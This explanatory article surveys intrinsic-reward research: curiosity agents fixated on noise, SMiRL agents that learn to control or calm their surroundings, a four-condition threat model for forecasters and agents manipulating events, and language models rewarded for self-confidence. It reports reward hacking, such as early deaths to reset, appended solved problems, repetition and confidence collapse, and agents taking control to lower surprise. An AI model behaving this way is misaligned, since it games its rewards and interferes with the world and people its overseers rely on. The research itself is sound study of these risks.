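The next test was a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states, in three versions: one without noise, one with a wall of flickering pixels, and one in which standing still replaced the view with a random photograph. Agents rewarded for learning progress visited 1,434 states on average with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, the most of any method in both cases. Without noise, another method visited slightly more states than they did, with 1,276.

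The tradeoff is clearer in Mountain Car, a simple control problem in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Hou and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could take an action that froze the car and returned random observations.

| Reward | Cells visited, no noise | Cells visited, noise available |
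|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error in Pathak's learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Pathak's features fell from 90.9% to 12.8%, which is the noisy TV problem again, in an environment where the agent observes two numbers. Learning progress held up best, but it led model disagreement by only 6 points over five runs, and its own results had a standard deviation of about 15 points. Without noise, it explored clearly less than three of the six rival methods. On Atari games, it had the highest score in four of six settings. When Hou and colleagues added a noise action to Space Invaders, the method that was strongest on the ordinary game lost its entire score, while learning progress lost 3.9%.

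The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Hou and colleagues call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, meaning that more reward should indicate more learning. They prove only that the reward is never less than a fixed multiple of the information gain and that, under certain conditions, one is zero exactly when the other is. This lower bound allows one experience to earn more reward than another even if the model learns less from it. The proof also assumes independent, bell-shaped noise of constant size, which a television with eight channels doesn't produce.

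Another problem is forgetting. Bhaskara and Wang (2026) object in *Curiosity-Critic* that both of Schmidhuber's rewards depend only on the latest transition, so neither accounts for the damage new learning does to old knowledge. The objection also applies to Hou and colleagues' reward. If a model is too small to remember two rooms at once, an agent that alternates between them gets rewarded for real improvement on every visit, because the model has forgotten the room in the meantime. The agent could do this indefinitely without the model getting better overall.

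Bhaskara and Wang would instead reward the total fall in error over everything the agent has ever seen. Computing that at every step is too expensive, but when future reward isn't discounted, the sum over a whole training run simplifies to

reward = current error − error that will remain after training

A small network, the critic, learns to estimate the second term. Setting that term to zero gives the original error reward, and replacing it with the error after one training step gives a simple version of the improvement reward. The method was tested on a 30-by-30 grid, half of it learnable and half pure noise, with the agent starting on the border. Bhaskara reports that late in training the agent spent about 70% of its steps in the learnable half and the rest on noise, even though its reward was designed to address this problem. An agent given the true noise level spent about 95% of its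 steps in the learnable half, and an agent rewarded for raw error spent 0% there.

### What a forecaster would do

Because the log score is surprise with a minus sign, the television that earns a curious agent 2.08 a step costs a forecaster scored on accuracy 2.08 a step. Here are the average rewards in the room from the start of this section, again for a model that learns a door from one push:

| Reward | New door | Familiar door | Television |
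|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |
| Error minus irreducible uncertainty | 2.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Improvement of the model | 2.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy (log score) | −2.08 | 0 | −2.08 |

An agent rewarded for accuracy would leave the television alone, or unplug it if it could. If anything, then, the noisy-TV experiments suggest that a forecaster able to choose would avoid randomness, and they are no evidence that forecasters will become fixated on it. This is an inference from the formula, since none of these experiments rewarded an agent for accuracy, but it assumes very little beyond reversing the sign of the reward.

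Many forecasters can't choose what they predict. When a developer gives a model a fixed list of questions, any honest forecaster gets a log loss of 0.69 on a question about a fair coin and can't switch to an easier one. A forecaster that picks its own web searches but not its questions is in largely the same position. Reading about random events won't raise its score on a question about inflation, so it has no reason to seek them out, and the only benefit of avoiding them is saving time.

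The table also shows a flaw that the two rewards share. Prediction error and accuracy each give the new door the same value as the television, so the curious agent wants both and the accuracy-rewarded agent avoids both. If a familiar door is available, the accuracy-rewarded agent never has a reason to open the new one, even though a single push would teach it everything about that door. If the only options were the new door and the television, an agent that planned far enough ahead would choose the door, because its prediction error is 2.08 on the first push and zero afterward. An agent that counted only the next step would be indifferent.

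But reversing the sign of a reward doesn't reverse every behavior. The curious agents that Burda and colleagues trained learned to avoid dying in many games, because death sent them back to the beginning, which they could already predict well. Agents trained to minimize surprise also learn to stay alive, for nearly the opposite reason. So we can't tell which of the two rewards an agent had just by seeing it protect itself.

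### Choosing experiments, questions and training data

The lesson that does carry over from the noisy TV is that a policy responds to its model's error signal whether or not the model is learning anything. Once the model is good, only irreducible uncertainty distinguishes one option from another. The sign of the reward then determines whether the agent seeks that uncertainty or avoids it, as a surprise minimizer does when it closes the market.

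This applies most directly to systems that choose their own data. Schmidhuber wrote in 1991 that rewarding expected improvement is useful for selecting training examples for any learning system, not just for agents that move around.

A laboratory robot that picks its next experiment according to where its model's last prediction was furthest off will keep going back to a faulty instrument. A language model that selects its own training text by highest loss has the same problem. Its average loss on random letters will be at least ln 26 (about 3.26) per letter however long it trains, while a good model's loss on ordinary prose is far lower. If 1% of the documents are random letters, a rule that keeps the 1% with the highest loss will eventually keep nothing else. Selecting for the lowest loss would fill the training set with boilerplate the model already predicts well. A system that writes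 its own forecasting questions could similarly end up asking about coin tosses if it is rewarded for error, or about sunrises if it is rewarded for accuracy.

Rewarding improvement is the better choice in all of these cases, but the agent that alternates between two rooms shows that measured improvement can occur without any learning when the system chooses where to measure it. Improvement is harder to fake on a test set that the system didn't choose and can't affect. The irreducible uncertainty in a fixed set of questions is the same before and after training, so it cancels out of the comparison, and apart from chance variation, a lower average error means that the model has learned something. Schmidhuber did roughly this when he judged his agent by the model's error on all of the world's deterministic reactions, wherever the agent had chosen to go.

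## Why do surprise-minimizing agents take control of their surroundings?

An agent that gets more reward for familiar observations can benefit from keeping its surroundings from changing. Berseth and colleagues tested this with SMiRL by training agents in games and simulations where things go wrong unless the agent intervenes.

### A reward for familiarity

SMiRL uses a density model, which estimates how common each state is. The model starts every episode with an empty record. At each step the agent acts, observes a new state, and receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability the model gave that state. The model then adds the state to its record.

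reward = log p(new state), with p fitted to the earlier states of the episode

In the Tetris experiment, the board was four cells wide and ten high. The model stored, for each of the 40 cells, the fraction of steps so far on which the cell had held a block, and the reward was the sum of 40 log probabilities. Suppose a cell near the top has held a block on 1% of steps. Leaving it empty lowers the reward by 0.01, and filling it lowers the reward by 4.6. The agent therefore gets the most reward by keeping the upper rows empty, which in Tetris requires clearing rows.

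The agent also observes the model's statistics and the step number, so it can learn how an action now will change what counts as familiar later. The same board could earn a high reward in one episode and a low one in another, and without this information the agent couldn't detect why. In *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*, Berseth (2020) explains that the agent can earn more reward by visiting states that are already familiar or by reaching states that will make later ones familiar. He attributes the complex behavior to the second.

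SMiRL's surprise differs slightly from a forecaster's because its density model estimates how common a state is rather than what comes next. If a lamp switches on and off at alternate steps, a forecaster that has seen the pattern predicts it perfectly and has no reason to interfere. SMiRL's model gives "on" and "off" 50% each, so the agent loses 0.69 in reward at every step and would gain by holding the switch down. SMiRL is therefore evidence about a reward that is similar to the accuracy reward but also penalizes regular change. Both rewards favor removing uncertainty that learning can't reduce.

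### What the agents did

After 3,000 rounds of training on Tetris, the surprise minimizer no longer lost, matching an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. Berseth and colleagues also trained two novelty-seeking agents, one with Pathak's learned features and one with random network distillation. Those agents made increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their play got worse. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the surprise minimizer learned to dodge fireballs.

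One simulated humanoid started out sliding toward a cliff at a meter per second and learned to brace itself against the ground and stop at the edge. Another learned to stay up on a pedestal while the simulation pushed it and threw boxes at it. The novelty seekers jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal, since a fall can go in many different ways.

Some agents made their surroundings calmer by removing moving objects. In the Atari game Assault, the surprise minimizer hid on the left of the screen and became good at shooting down ships. In Carnival, another shooting game, it reduced the number of moving objects.

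Surprise minimizers will also accept surprise for a while if it leads somewhere calmer. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent, and a safe room lies behind doors whose positions change every episode. On its own, SMiRL didn't explore enough to find the room. With an added bonus for rarely visited locations, the agent learned to search for the doors, accepting higher surprise early in the episode for much lower surprise later. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) similarly found that when agents could see only part of their environment, minimizing the entropy of the states they visited led them both to gather information and to gain control. So an agent rewarded for low surprise does sometimes open an unfamiliar door. It had no reason to in the room with the television, where a perfectly predictable door was also available, but HauntedHouse offers no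 option that safe until the agent finds the room.

The agents survived partly because of how the researchers set up the episodes. In Doom, agents at first learned to die as soon as possible, because dying returned them to a familiar starting state, so Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, agents quickly stacked pieces into a single tower to end the game, so the researchers let the board reset while the episode and its record of past states continued. This behavior is expected because the reward is the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero. Each further step can only lower the agent's total reward or leave it unchanged, and ending the episode prevents further losses. A forecaster with a log score would have the same incentive to stop answering if not answering scored zero.

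### Why disturbance leads to control and calm leads to inactivity

Berseth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a robot that builds a shelter against changing weather. Some invented numbers show when this is worthwhile. Suppose eight kinds of weather are equally likely at each step, so that being outdoors costs ln 8, or 2.08, a step. Building takes ten steps, each with a surprise of 5 because the robot is doing unfamiliar things. Indoors, the surprise is zero. Then

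extra cost of building: 10 × (5 − 2.08) = 29.2

saving: 2.08 for every step indoors

The robot needs about 14 steps indoors to recover the reward it gives up by building the shelter. If it discounts future reward, it builds only when its discount factor is above about 0.948, so at 0.9 it stays out in the rain.

Now suppose the sky is always clear. Being outdoors carries no penalty, while building still carries a penalty of 50, so the best policy is to stand still. The reward is defined the same way in both cases, and only the weather determines whether the robot builds or does nothing.

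Berseth and colleagues estimated the entropy of the states that different agents visited to measure how much disturbance an environment contains. The table gives the change in entropy relative to an agent that acts at random.

| Environment | Surprise minimizer | Novelty seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Doom, defending a line | −43.1 | −0.3 |
| Tetris | −11.9 | +1.5 |
| Doom, taking cover | −7.3 | −1.2 |
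| Assault | −56.9 | +11.3 |
| Gravitar | −26.5 | +30.8 |
| Berzerk | −2.9 | +17.2 |
| River Raid | +5.8 | −5.5 |

In the first three environments, the novelty seeker could hardly add to the existing disorder, while the surprise minimizer removed a good deal of it. Berzerk shows the opposite pattern. In River Raid, the surprise minimizer ended up with more entropy than random play, so the reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to control anything. A fall in entropy doesn't prove control either, because an agent can also lower entropy by moving less than a random agent does.

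*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) describes two small worlds, and a surprise-minimizing agent takes control of its surroundings in only one of them. In that world, butterflies fly about at random, and the agent catches them because each catch leaves one fewer thing moving. The other world is a static maze with a goal, where the agent stands in place. An agent rewarded for more surprise finds its way through the maze but avoids catching butterflies.

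### The dark room

Philosophers and neuroscientists were arguing about this kind of inactivity well before SMiRL. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things perceive and act to keep their surprise low. (Free energy is never smaller than surprise, so reducing it limits surprise.) Critics objected that an animal built this way would find the nearest dark, unchanging room and never leave. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

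Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as its senses. An animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 1% at any moment will leave a dark room. Its sensations there have zero entropy because nothing varies, but its surprise is −ln 0.01, or 4.6, at every moment it stays. Cave animals, whose models give darkness a high probability, will remain. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversions to dehydration and low blood sugar as examples of expectations that natural selection could have built in.

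This is a good answer for animals, but it depends on expectations that persist however long the animal stays in the room. SMiRL's density model has no such expectations, so the agent comes to expect whatever room it stays in. If 99 of the first 100 states in an episode are dark, the model gives darkness a probability of about 99%, and the next dark state has a surprise of about 0.01 nats. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) also argues that Friston's reply relies on built-in expectations that a reward without preferences doesn't have.

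Designers can build such expectations into the model. In one Tetris experiment, Berseth and colleagues loaded the model's record with a chosen board, such as a checkerboard, before the episode began. The agent then arranged its blocks to resemble that board, so the model's expectation became the policy's goal. By the same logic, if an agent were rewarded for low surprise under a fixed, pretrained model, the reward would push it toward whatever that model already expects, which would not necessarily leave it idle.

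Thornton, the information theorist in the conversation, worries that this makes the theory too flexible. He imagines four camera robots at a football match that see the same pink blob but minimize surprise under different models. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline. A second, whose model expects images made of blobs, does nothing. A third, whose model makes untextured color improbable, wanders off until it comes across a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth recognizes the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that for any environment one model has the lowest average surprise, and that selection will favor it. Clark, the philosopher, doubts that this explains every important feature of a creature.

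As Thornton's example shows, we can't predict what an artificial agent will do just from knowing that it minimizes surprise. We also need to know what its model expects and what it observes. Berseth and colleagues similarly note that SMiRL's behavior depends strongly on which observations the designer includes.

### Switching between seeking and avoiding surprise

Since surprise minimizers fail in calm worlds and surprise maximizers fail in disturbed ones, Hugessen and colleagues built an agent that chooses between the two rewards. At the start of each episode, a simple selection algorithm picks one of them. At the end, the algorithm receives a score for its choice:

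score = |entropy of the states visited − entropy under random actions| / entropy under random actions

The score measures how much the agent changes entropy, in either direction, relative to the entropy that random actions produce. Suppose random actions produce an entropy of 10. If minimizing surprise lowers it to 9 and maximizing raises it to 15, the scores are 0.1 and 0.5, and the algorithm comes to favor maximizing. If minimizing instead lowers it to 3 and maximizing raises it only to 11, the algorithm comes to favor minimizing.

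The agent chose to seek surprise in the maze and to avoid it in Tetris, and did well at both. On a large butterfly map, it learned to minimize surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. On a small map, it learned to avoid the butterflies. Random movement already catches most of them in a small space, so an agent could make about as much difference by avoiding them as by catching them. The score does not include the researchers' goal of catching butterflies.

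The algorithm was less useful in ordinary games. In simplified versions of Space Invaders and Seaquest, an agent trained on the game's score visited states with about the same entropy as a random agent, so controlling entropy in either direction had little to do with playing well. The algorithm also has a safety drawback, because it fixes the dark-room problem by selecting whichever reward gives the agent more influence over its surroundings, which is the opposite of what a designer would want from a predictor meant to leave the world alone.

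Furutanpey and Dustdar object to the switching itself, because the reward keeps changing while the agent is trying to learn from it. They propose a single reward:

reward = expected information gain − λ × irreducible uncertainty

While there is something to learn, the first term dominates and the agent explores. Once there is nothing left to learn, only the second term remains, and the agent prefers less random outcomes. The researchers tested a practical approximation in small versions of the two worlds, with 15 runs per method.

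| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| Surprise minimization (SMiRL) | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement among several models | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| Random network distillation | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| The single combined reward | 3.47 | 0.79 |

The table confirms SMiRL's failure in the maze, but it is weak evidence for the new reward because random network distillation, an ordinary novelty reward from 2018, also did well in both worlds. The maze figures are also the highest each agent reached during training. By the end, the agent with the combined reward was reaching the exit in only 4% of episodes, and the other agents without a task reward had declined as well. These agents had no reason to go to the exit once they had learned the maze.

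The combined reward also suggests that adding curiosity to a surprise minimizer may only delay its incentive to control its surroundings. Once the agent has learned all it can about a world with random disturbances, it can increase its reward only by reducing surprise, which requires finding or creating a less random environment.

### Is prediction the problem?

An agent can neglect its task even when its reward is unrelated to prediction. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that any high-reward state can become an agent's dark room. Its example is a robot that is rewarded for washing dirty clothes and soils clean ones so that it can keep washing.

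An experiment from November 2026 tested a reward with a strict upper limit. In Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also has three artificial needs, for exploring, grasping and opening, which grow over time. The reward for satisfying them is the fall in a total called the drive:

reward = drive before the step − drive after it, where drive is the sum of the squared needs

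Each of the three needs starts at 0.5, so the drive starts at 3 × 0.25, or 0.75. The rewards over an episode add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so they can never exceed 0.75. Metoyer then gave the agents an action that set all three needs to zero.

Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without that action and in 2 of 80 with it. They learned a second task in 20 of 20 runs without it and in 0 of 20 with it.

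The reward favored solving the task. On every layout Metoyer checked, the agent could reset its needs once or twice, still reach the goal, and earn at least 1.46, almost double the most it could earn without solving. The trained agents didn't prefer the easy reward or use the reset obsessively. Depending on the setting, they used it on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% if they had chosen among the seven actions at random. Their behavior stayed close to random, and they still collected over 90% of the available satisfaction. Metoyer suggests that these frequent small rewards drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal, but didn't test that explanation.

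Some agents without the reset action did exploit the reward by repeatedly dropping a key and picking it up again to relieve the same need. At one rate of need growth, 18 of 20 runs ended this way. This didn't help the agents either, because their other two needs stayed high, and no agent kept doing it in the second task. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset press was enough to fix the reset problem, and agents learned the task in all 20 runs. With a penalty of 0.01, only 3 runs succeeded.

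Metoyer's results support a broader explanation of why agents neglect their tasks. If an agent can collect most of a reward without doing the task, training may never get it to do the task, even when also doing the task would earn more. Agents that get stuck on a noisy TV or stand still in a maze fit this description. But the satiation study doesn't show agents seeking control over anything outside themselves, and its agents failed to find the best policy. SMiRL's agents, in contrast, took control because they had learned to earn their reward well.

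A reward for prediction differs from other rewards in how much of the world it covers. The washing robot has a reason to interfere with clothes, but an agent rewarded for low surprise has a reason to interfere with anything it observes that varies, whether butterflies, enemy ships or weather. If it observes people, their unpredictability reduces its reward too.

### Four conditions for control

These experiments suggest four conditions under which a reward for low surprise produces an agent that takes control.

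For an agent to learn to control its surroundings, training has to credit its actions with the surprise that follows. This happens in SMiRL because the reward trains the policy. The forecasting model in the market example had the same score but no preference about closing the market, because training adjusted only its forecasts.

The agent's horizon has to be long enough for control to reduce surprise within it. The robot with a discount factor of 0.9 never builds the shelter, and an agent that counted only the next few steps would never search HauntedHouse for a door. A short horizon is enough if control reduces surprise immediately.

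The agent must be able to reduce the disturbance or get away from it. For example, a robot in the rain that can neither build a shelter nor go indoors will get wet regardless of its reward.

And something has to disturb the environment in the first place. Otherwise the likely result is inactivity, as in the maze.

Here is how some familiar kinds of system compare.

| System | Credit for low surprise | Long enough horizon | Effective actions | Disturbed environment |
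|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle trained on recorded answers | No | No | Only through its readers | Yes |
| Forecaster trained on live events | Yes, for its forecasts | Until the question resolves | Only if people respond | Yes |
| Agent rewarded for a task | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Agent rewarded for accurate predictions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |

The oracle is very different from SMiRL, because training compares its answers with records that those answers can't change. Nothing in that process would teach it that a calmer world brings better scores.

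A live forecaster is closer to a surprise-minimizing agent. If training rewards its forecasts according to how events turn out, a forecast that made its own event more predictable would be rewarded for doing so. This doesn't require a long horizon, because the effect only has to occur before the question resolves. Most forecasters have little effect on events because few people will act on one forecast among thousands, but that protection weakens as forecasters become influential.

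An autonomous agent usually meets the last three conditions, so the risk depends largely on the first, which is whether training rewards its actions for making its predictions accurate. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) said that language models lacked a tight loop between acting in the world and perceiving the effects, and that closing the loop might create a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world. Language-model agents that run programs and read the results now have much of that loop. But perceiving the effects of an action isn't the same as being rewarded for predicting them, and an agent trained only on task success doesn't meet the first condition.

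In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), language-model agents carried out household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld and predicted at each step what they would observe next. Completing a task earned a reward of 10. The prediction reward was 0.1 times the change in accuracy since the previous step, so it could add or subtract at most 0.1 over a whole episode. Even so, with the standard training method, agents at three model sizes ended up with nearly perfect predictions and almost no completed tasks. Wang describes them as drifting toward familiar states. This is another case of the dark room, which the fourth condition would lead us to expect because little in a simulated household changes unless the agent changes it.

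The reward was so small that the planner in the market example would have ignored it. Wang traces its power to the training method, which compares several attempts at the same task and rescales the differences between their rewards to a standard size. When every attempt fails, the prediction reward can supply most of the remaining difference, and rescaling makes even a tiny difference large. A small bonus for accuracy can therefore have a large influence unless the training method keeps it small. Multiplying accuracy by 0.03 or 0.01 instead of 0.1 didn't prevent the collapse. When Wang removed only the division that does the rescaling, agents with the prediction reward completed 51.6% of tasks, compared with 49.5% for ordinary agents without it.

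## What happens when language models are rewarded for their own confidence?

Developers usually teach a language model to reason by giving it problems with known answers and rewarding the correct attempts. Answer keys are expensive, and for some problems none exist. Since 2025, several research groups have instead tried rewarding the model for being confident. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so training that raises confidence might also raise accuracy.

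Rewarding a language model for its own confidence often improves its accuracy at first. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters this way on 7,500 math problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 67.3% to 79.2%, compared with 82.6% for the same model trained with an answer key. On programming problems, which neither version had trained on, the confidence reward raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the answer key didn't help.

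### Three ways to score confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position *t*, it assigns a probability pₜ(v) to every token *v* in its vocabulary, then samples one. Let T be the number of tokens in an answer and V the number in the vocabulary.

The entropy reward is the model's average uncertainty about its next token, with the sign flipped:

entropy reward = −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ), where H(pₜ) = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

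Self-certainty, the reward that Zhao and colleagues used, measures how far the model's probabilities are from U, a distribution that gives every token the same probability:

self-certainty = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(T × V)) Σₜ Σᵥ log(V × pₜ(v))

A third reward uses only the tokens yₜ that the model wrote. It is the average of log pₜ(yₜ), which is the negative of the text's average surprise.

Suppose the vocabulary is just "yes", "no" and "maybe", and the model writes a three-token answer, drawing "yes" each time.

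| Position | Probabilities of yes, no, maybe | Surprise | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.4999, 0.0001 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.43 |
| Average | | 0.31 | 0.48 | 1.64 |

The three rewards for this answer are −0.31, −0.48 and 1.64. The rewards based on surprise and entropy are lowest at the third position, where "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely. Self-certainty is highest there, because it averages the logarithms of all the probabilities and "maybe" is almost ruled out. A model can therefore get a high self-certainty reward by ruling tokens out, even if it hasn't settled on one.

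### Surprise minimization with nothing outside

The third reward is the negative of surprise, as in SMiRL, where agents earned reward by keeping their surroundings familiar. A language model can earn this reward by making its own answers more predictable. If training takes a model from answering "yes" half the time to answering "yes" 95% of the time, its average surprise at its own answer falls by as much as it did when the market closed, but only the model's text has changed.

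The model also has nothing to learn about its text, because it draws each token from the same probabilities that the reward uses. If the loss is the surprise of a whole text y that the model wrote, the fitting term in its derivative is

E[−∇ log p(y)] = −Σ p(y) × ∇p(y)/p(y) = −∇ Σ p(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. So all of the pressure comes from the term for changing the data, and here the data are the model's own words.

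Researchers call both confidence rewards and curiosity rewards "intrinsic", but the two can have opposite effects, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. Curiosity rewards lead an agent toward unfamiliar states, while confidence rewards concentrate probability on fewer outputs.

### Sharpening what the model already prefers

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that confidence rewards mostly sharpen preferences that a model already has. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and "unsupervised" means without an answer key.) They mathematically analyze a closely related reward, majority voting, in which the model answers a question several times and earns 1 for each answer that matches the most common one.

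Training often includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from an earlier version of the model. If the most common answer has probability p, the best response to this reward is

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Rewarding the most common answer multiplies its odds by the same factor in every round. With a factor of 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73% and then 84%. Another answer that starts at 35% falls to 9% over the same three rounds, even if it is correct.

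Real updates go only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that p still approaches 1 if the most common answer stays the same and every update makes progress. They checked this on four math problems. The probabilities of the most common answers started between 7% and 15% and exceeded 98% after 50 training steps. The proof covers only majority voting. They sketch a similar argument for several other rewards, but not for self-certainty, which can be high even for an improbable answer.

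In another test, the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on each of 25 math problems, using the log-probability of its own text as the reward. After training, the model's top answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already had, whether right or wrong.

Sharpening can still raise accuracy a lot. A model that gets a problem right on 60% of its attempts will get it right almost every time once training has concentrated its answers. The benefit can also spread to other problems. He and colleagues trained the model, one problem at a time, on six problems where the answers with the highest reward were mostly wrong, and it began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

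According to Yang and colleagues, an entropy reward helps only if the model already gives useful probability to good solutions and its confidence tracks correctness on the problems at hand. When both conditions hold, the reward brings out an ability that the model had but used unreliably. In an extreme case, the smallest model that Zhao and colleagues trained initially answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2% on GSM8K, but scored 71.1% after training with self-certainty. The model probably had most of this ability already, since it is hard to believe that it could learn that much arithmetic from its own confidence.

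### When gains turn into collapse

He and colleagues next trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 problems. Majority voting initially did as well as training with an answer key, and sometimes better. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tuned the settings for five different rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

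The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the product of all the token probabilities made the model's answers too short, because the product shrinks with every added token. Rewards that average over tokens led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Models trained with self-certainty or majority voting declined more slowly.

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model's average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80 of training, while its accuracy on math problems fell from 73.4% to zero. In one answer, a model trained this way repeatedly listed and rechecked the divisors of 284 but left out 142, even though it had already worked out that 284/2 = 142. Its self-certainty on this problem was higher than before its accuracy fell.

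The starting model strongly affects when collapse comes. Under the same majority-voting reward, seven models that He and colleagues tested collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with an answer key. This fits the idea that the reward works for as long as a model's confidence is a good guide to correctness.

Training on less data also helped the model avoid collapse. With 32 or 128 problems, it didn't collapse in 600 steps, while with 512 or more it did. It didn't collapse even on 32 problems chosen because its most common answer was wrong, and its scores on two math competitions improved. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's behavior only locally. In support, they found that training on 512 problems moved the model about twice as far from its starting point as training on 32.

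### Computer code

Programs are a harder test because two correct ones can look very different. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. They compared four confidence rewards with the usual reward for passing tests.

With test-based rewards, accuracy on the benchmark LiveCodeBench reached 15.4% after 100 steps. With the entropy reward, it peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps and then declined. With self-certainty, it had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Very short answers and endless predictable ones both score well on confidence. Under all four confidence rewards, the average answer shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer by step 100, while test-based training kept it at about 5,300. In runs of 150 steps or more, three of the four confidence rewards ended with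 answers of about 8,000 tokens, almost at the length limit.

Jin and colleagues also tried random rewards in a version of the experiment that allowed longer answers. The model scored 15.2% after training with random rewards and 14.5% after training with the best confidence reward, so confidence was no better than noise as a training signal for this model.

The results were very different for a newer model with 4 billion parameters. It scored 41.5% on the same benchmark with self-certainty rewards and 34.6% with test-based rewards, and the lead lasted until the run ended at step 105. The two rewards did equally well on a later set of problems. Jin and colleagues attribute the lead to the model's greater capacity, but size can't be the whole explanation, because a 7-billion-parameter model did worse with every confidence reward than with tests. The lead would also make sense if the newer model's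 confidence matched correctness more closely, but they don't report testing this.

Training can also weaken this match. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, self-certainty training raised confidence in correct and incorrect programs alike, so confidence was a poorer guide to which programs worked than after test-based training. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite on math problems, where confidence best distinguished right answers from wrong ones in their self-certainty model. Training length may explain some of the difference. Even in Zhao's 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K was higher after 10 steps (81.1%) than at the end of training (79.2%).

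### Countermeasures

Zhao and colleagues found one exploit when they scored confidence with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained began appending a second problem, already solved, to its answers. The easy extra text raised the average confidence, and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when they scored each answer with the current model instead. But that remedy works only against this exploit, since He, Jin and Lu describe collapses that happened with rewards computed from the current model.

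Jin and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the starting model slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Stopping early is more effective. When they switched from self-certainty to test-based rewards after 50 steps, the model reached 15.1%, about the same as with test-based rewards from the beginning. Those 50 steps of confidence training did no lasting harm, but they didn't improve the final result either. When they switched after 105 steps, the model reached only 12.0%.

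Lu and colleagues changed the reward itself. Their method ranks the tokens in each answer by self-certainty and averages them at ten levels, from the most certain tokens to the least. One answer beats another if it scores higher at eight or more levels, so a few extremely confident passages are no longer enough. An answer earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the other answers to the same problem, and very short answers are excluded. In one comparison, accuracy with this method fell from a peak of 73.4% to 72.7% by the end of training, while with plain self-certainty it fell from 69.7% to 62.7%. On one of three models, the method beat training with an answer key by 3 points, averaged over 12 benchmarks. But it still never checks whether an answer is correct, so a wrong answer that outscores the others at every level would also earn the reward.

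*Know When to Explore* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reward for correct answers and adds a small one based on certainty. Certainty lowers the reward on problems where the model fails more than 40% of its attempts, which encourages it to try something else, and raises the reward on easier problems. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, this improved accuracy by 2.9 points on the 2024 edition of a difficult math competition and by 1.3 points on the 2025 edition. Confidence is safer here than as the main reward, because a wrong answer can no longer earn the main reward.

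### The cheapest route to a good score

A model can become more confident by getting better at solving problems, but also through shortcuts such as writing less, repeating itself or adding a problem it has already solved. Both raise the reward, and with enough training the model often ended up using the shortcuts. A good internal score therefore need not come from better predictions. Because nothing in the reward depended on the outside world, these experiments can't show whether a model would interfere with outside events to improve its score.

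When a model is scored on real events with a proper scoring rule, unwarranted confidence lowers its expected score unless the forecast affects the event. The model can then improve its expected score only by learning more or, if it can, by changing the event or choosing an easier one.

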